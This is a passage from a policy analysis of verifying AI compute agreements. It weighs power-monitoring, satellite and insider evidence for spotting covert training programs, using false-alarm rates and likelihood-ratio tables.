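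### Where detection breaks down, and one measured base rate

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals by how small a hidden facility can be before each detection method fails. It cites a satellite-image classifier that found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all four below that size. At 100 H100-equivalents, the hardware fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

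Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go unnoticed if its owner actively conceals it. The AI Futures Project's median of 1.5 million would fill 15 sites of 100,000 or 150 sites of 10,000, so the two estimates are compatible only if the program spreads its chips across many sites.

Missing ownership records are also common. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's data links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.1 million are attributed only to China, and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. At the start of an agreement, a chip without a known owner would therefore be weak evidence of a covert program. It would become stronger evidence after honest owners had time to register their chips.

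Few studies in this literature measure how often innocent organizations show a suspicious signal. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) does so while examining whether electricity records could reveal small groups of chips. Sixteen H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. A training site also runs day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing. Among 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only 6 had a load as steady as a training site's.

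If every hidden site on its own meter has such a steady load, the measured buildings imply that the load is about 130 times as likely there as in an ordinary building. A national model of commercial buildings puts the rate among ordinary buildings much lower, at about 7.5 in 492,000, which raises the ratio to around 65,000. A verifier checking those 492,000 buildings would get about 3,700 false alarms at the measured rate and seven or eight at the modeled rate. The measured buildings were a convenience sample, so the true rate could fall between the two estimates or outside them.

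Barnett's eight chips would draw about 13 kilowatts, and utilities have found loads of this size before. BC Hydro, in Canada, cut electricity theft, mostly by cannabis growers, by more than 80%, and Parshall estimates that a typical growing site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. Sacramento's utility once reported customers to the police at less than a third of the chips' load. The simplest way to avoid detection is to hide behind a larger customer's meter. Parshall estimates that finding such sites could in many scenarios take around 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the US workplace-safety agency carries out now.

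These ratios can't be used to tell a covert program from a coding company. Parshall's comparison leaves out declared data centers, which also run day and night. A steady load at an undeclared address is good evidence of hidden machines, but those machines might be mining cryptocurrency.

| Estimate or proposal | What it measures or orders by | False-alarm rates | Lawful comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
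| AI Futures Project's model | Computing that a state could divert | None in the published range | None |
| Scher | Informal costs and benefits | None | Firms serving existing models; status of agent developers left open |
| Baker and colleagues | Type of method, unranked | None in the comparison of layers | Any declared user of thousands of chips |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Facility size at which detection fails | None | Ordinary buildings and heavy power users |
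| Parshall | Size and steadiness of electrical load | 0.8% measured, 0.002% modeled | Commercial buildings, without declared data centers |

None of the five uses agentic product companies as its comparison group. That is reasonable given their purpose, which is mostly to find hidden chips or confirm declarations. But it means a verifier cannot take a ratio from them for the harder problem of judging what a known developer intends.

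### Insiders and their documents

An engineer may know what a model is for, which meters cannot measure. Scher and Thiergart write that spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews could show how capable a secret project's models are. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include whistleblower protection, and four include interviews or other human intelligence.

The value of a tip depends on how many people could give one. Suppose each member of a covert program has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A program with 200 staff has an 87% chance of producing a report, and one with 20 staff has an 18% chance. If a lawful company has 1,000 employees, each with a 0.01% chance of making a false or mistaken accusation, it has a 9.5% chance of facing one. A report is about 9 times as likely from the larger program as from the company,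 but only about twice as likely from the smaller program.

Rewards increase both true and false reports. Scher takes as a model the US securities regulator's program, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If rewards doubled the true and false reports in the example, the chance of a report from the larger program would rise to 98%, but the ratio would fall from 9 to 5.4. That may be worthwhile for a verifier with the staff to check more tips.

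Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Asylum would protect honest witnesses, but it could attract people with invented stories. Before the 2003 Iraq war, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile biological weapons laboratories. American analysts relied heavily on his account, and the WMD Commission later concluded that he had fabricated it.

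Sincere mistakes are probably a bigger problem at agentic product companies. An employee who sees a coding model learning to book travel and manage accounts may believe the company is building a forbidden agent. The opposite mistake is also possible. If a covert program involves only a small part of a large company, most staff can truthfully tell an interviewer they know nothing about it.

Polygraphs would not settle whether an AI agent program is covert. In its 2003 polygraph review, the National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A fairly accurate test set to catch 8 of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, giving a failed test a likelihood ratio of 5. Requiring stronger signs of deception to fail someone would reduce the number of innocent people who fail to about 40 and raise the ratio to about 50, but the test would then catch only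 2 of the spies.

The table gives rough judgments for evidence from people and documents, assuming the verifier can conduct interviews and obtain files. Only the polygraph figures come from a published calculation.

| Evidence | Covert program | Agentic product company | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider's general accusation | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Staff contradict one another about a project's purpose | 40% | 10% | 4 |
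| An employee who knows of the program, if there is one, fails a polygraph | 80% | 16% | 5 |
| An insider's report leads inspectors to undeclared chips or models | 10% | 0.2% | 50 |
| Genuine internal files show that managers knew a declaration was false | 20% | 0.2% | 100 |

The last two have high ratios because inspectors can check them without trusting the source, but they still miss most covert programs. The 0.2% figure for lawful companies allows for firms that concealed something else, such as an unannounced product or a breach of export rules. A verifier should rule out these other explanations before concluding that the hidden work is an agent program.

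A memo about building a general agent is weak evidence of a covert program, since Cursor has said publicly that it wants a more general model. A memo about keeping such a model off the register would be much stronger evidence. Scher proposes that several employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that their organization is doing no restricted research. Employees in a competent covert program would sign anyway, but their signatures would make it harder for managers to dismiss a contradictory memo as a misunderstanding.

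Research usually leaves such records, as Scher points out, and investigators could obtain them with search warrants. The main danger is forgery. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article from the CIA, argues that AI will flood the world with disinformation and noise and so make human sources more important. But AI could also help a false witness fabricate years of convincing emails. Inspectors should therefore give more weight to files they copy from a company's own servers and can check against its computing logs and payments than to files an informant brings.
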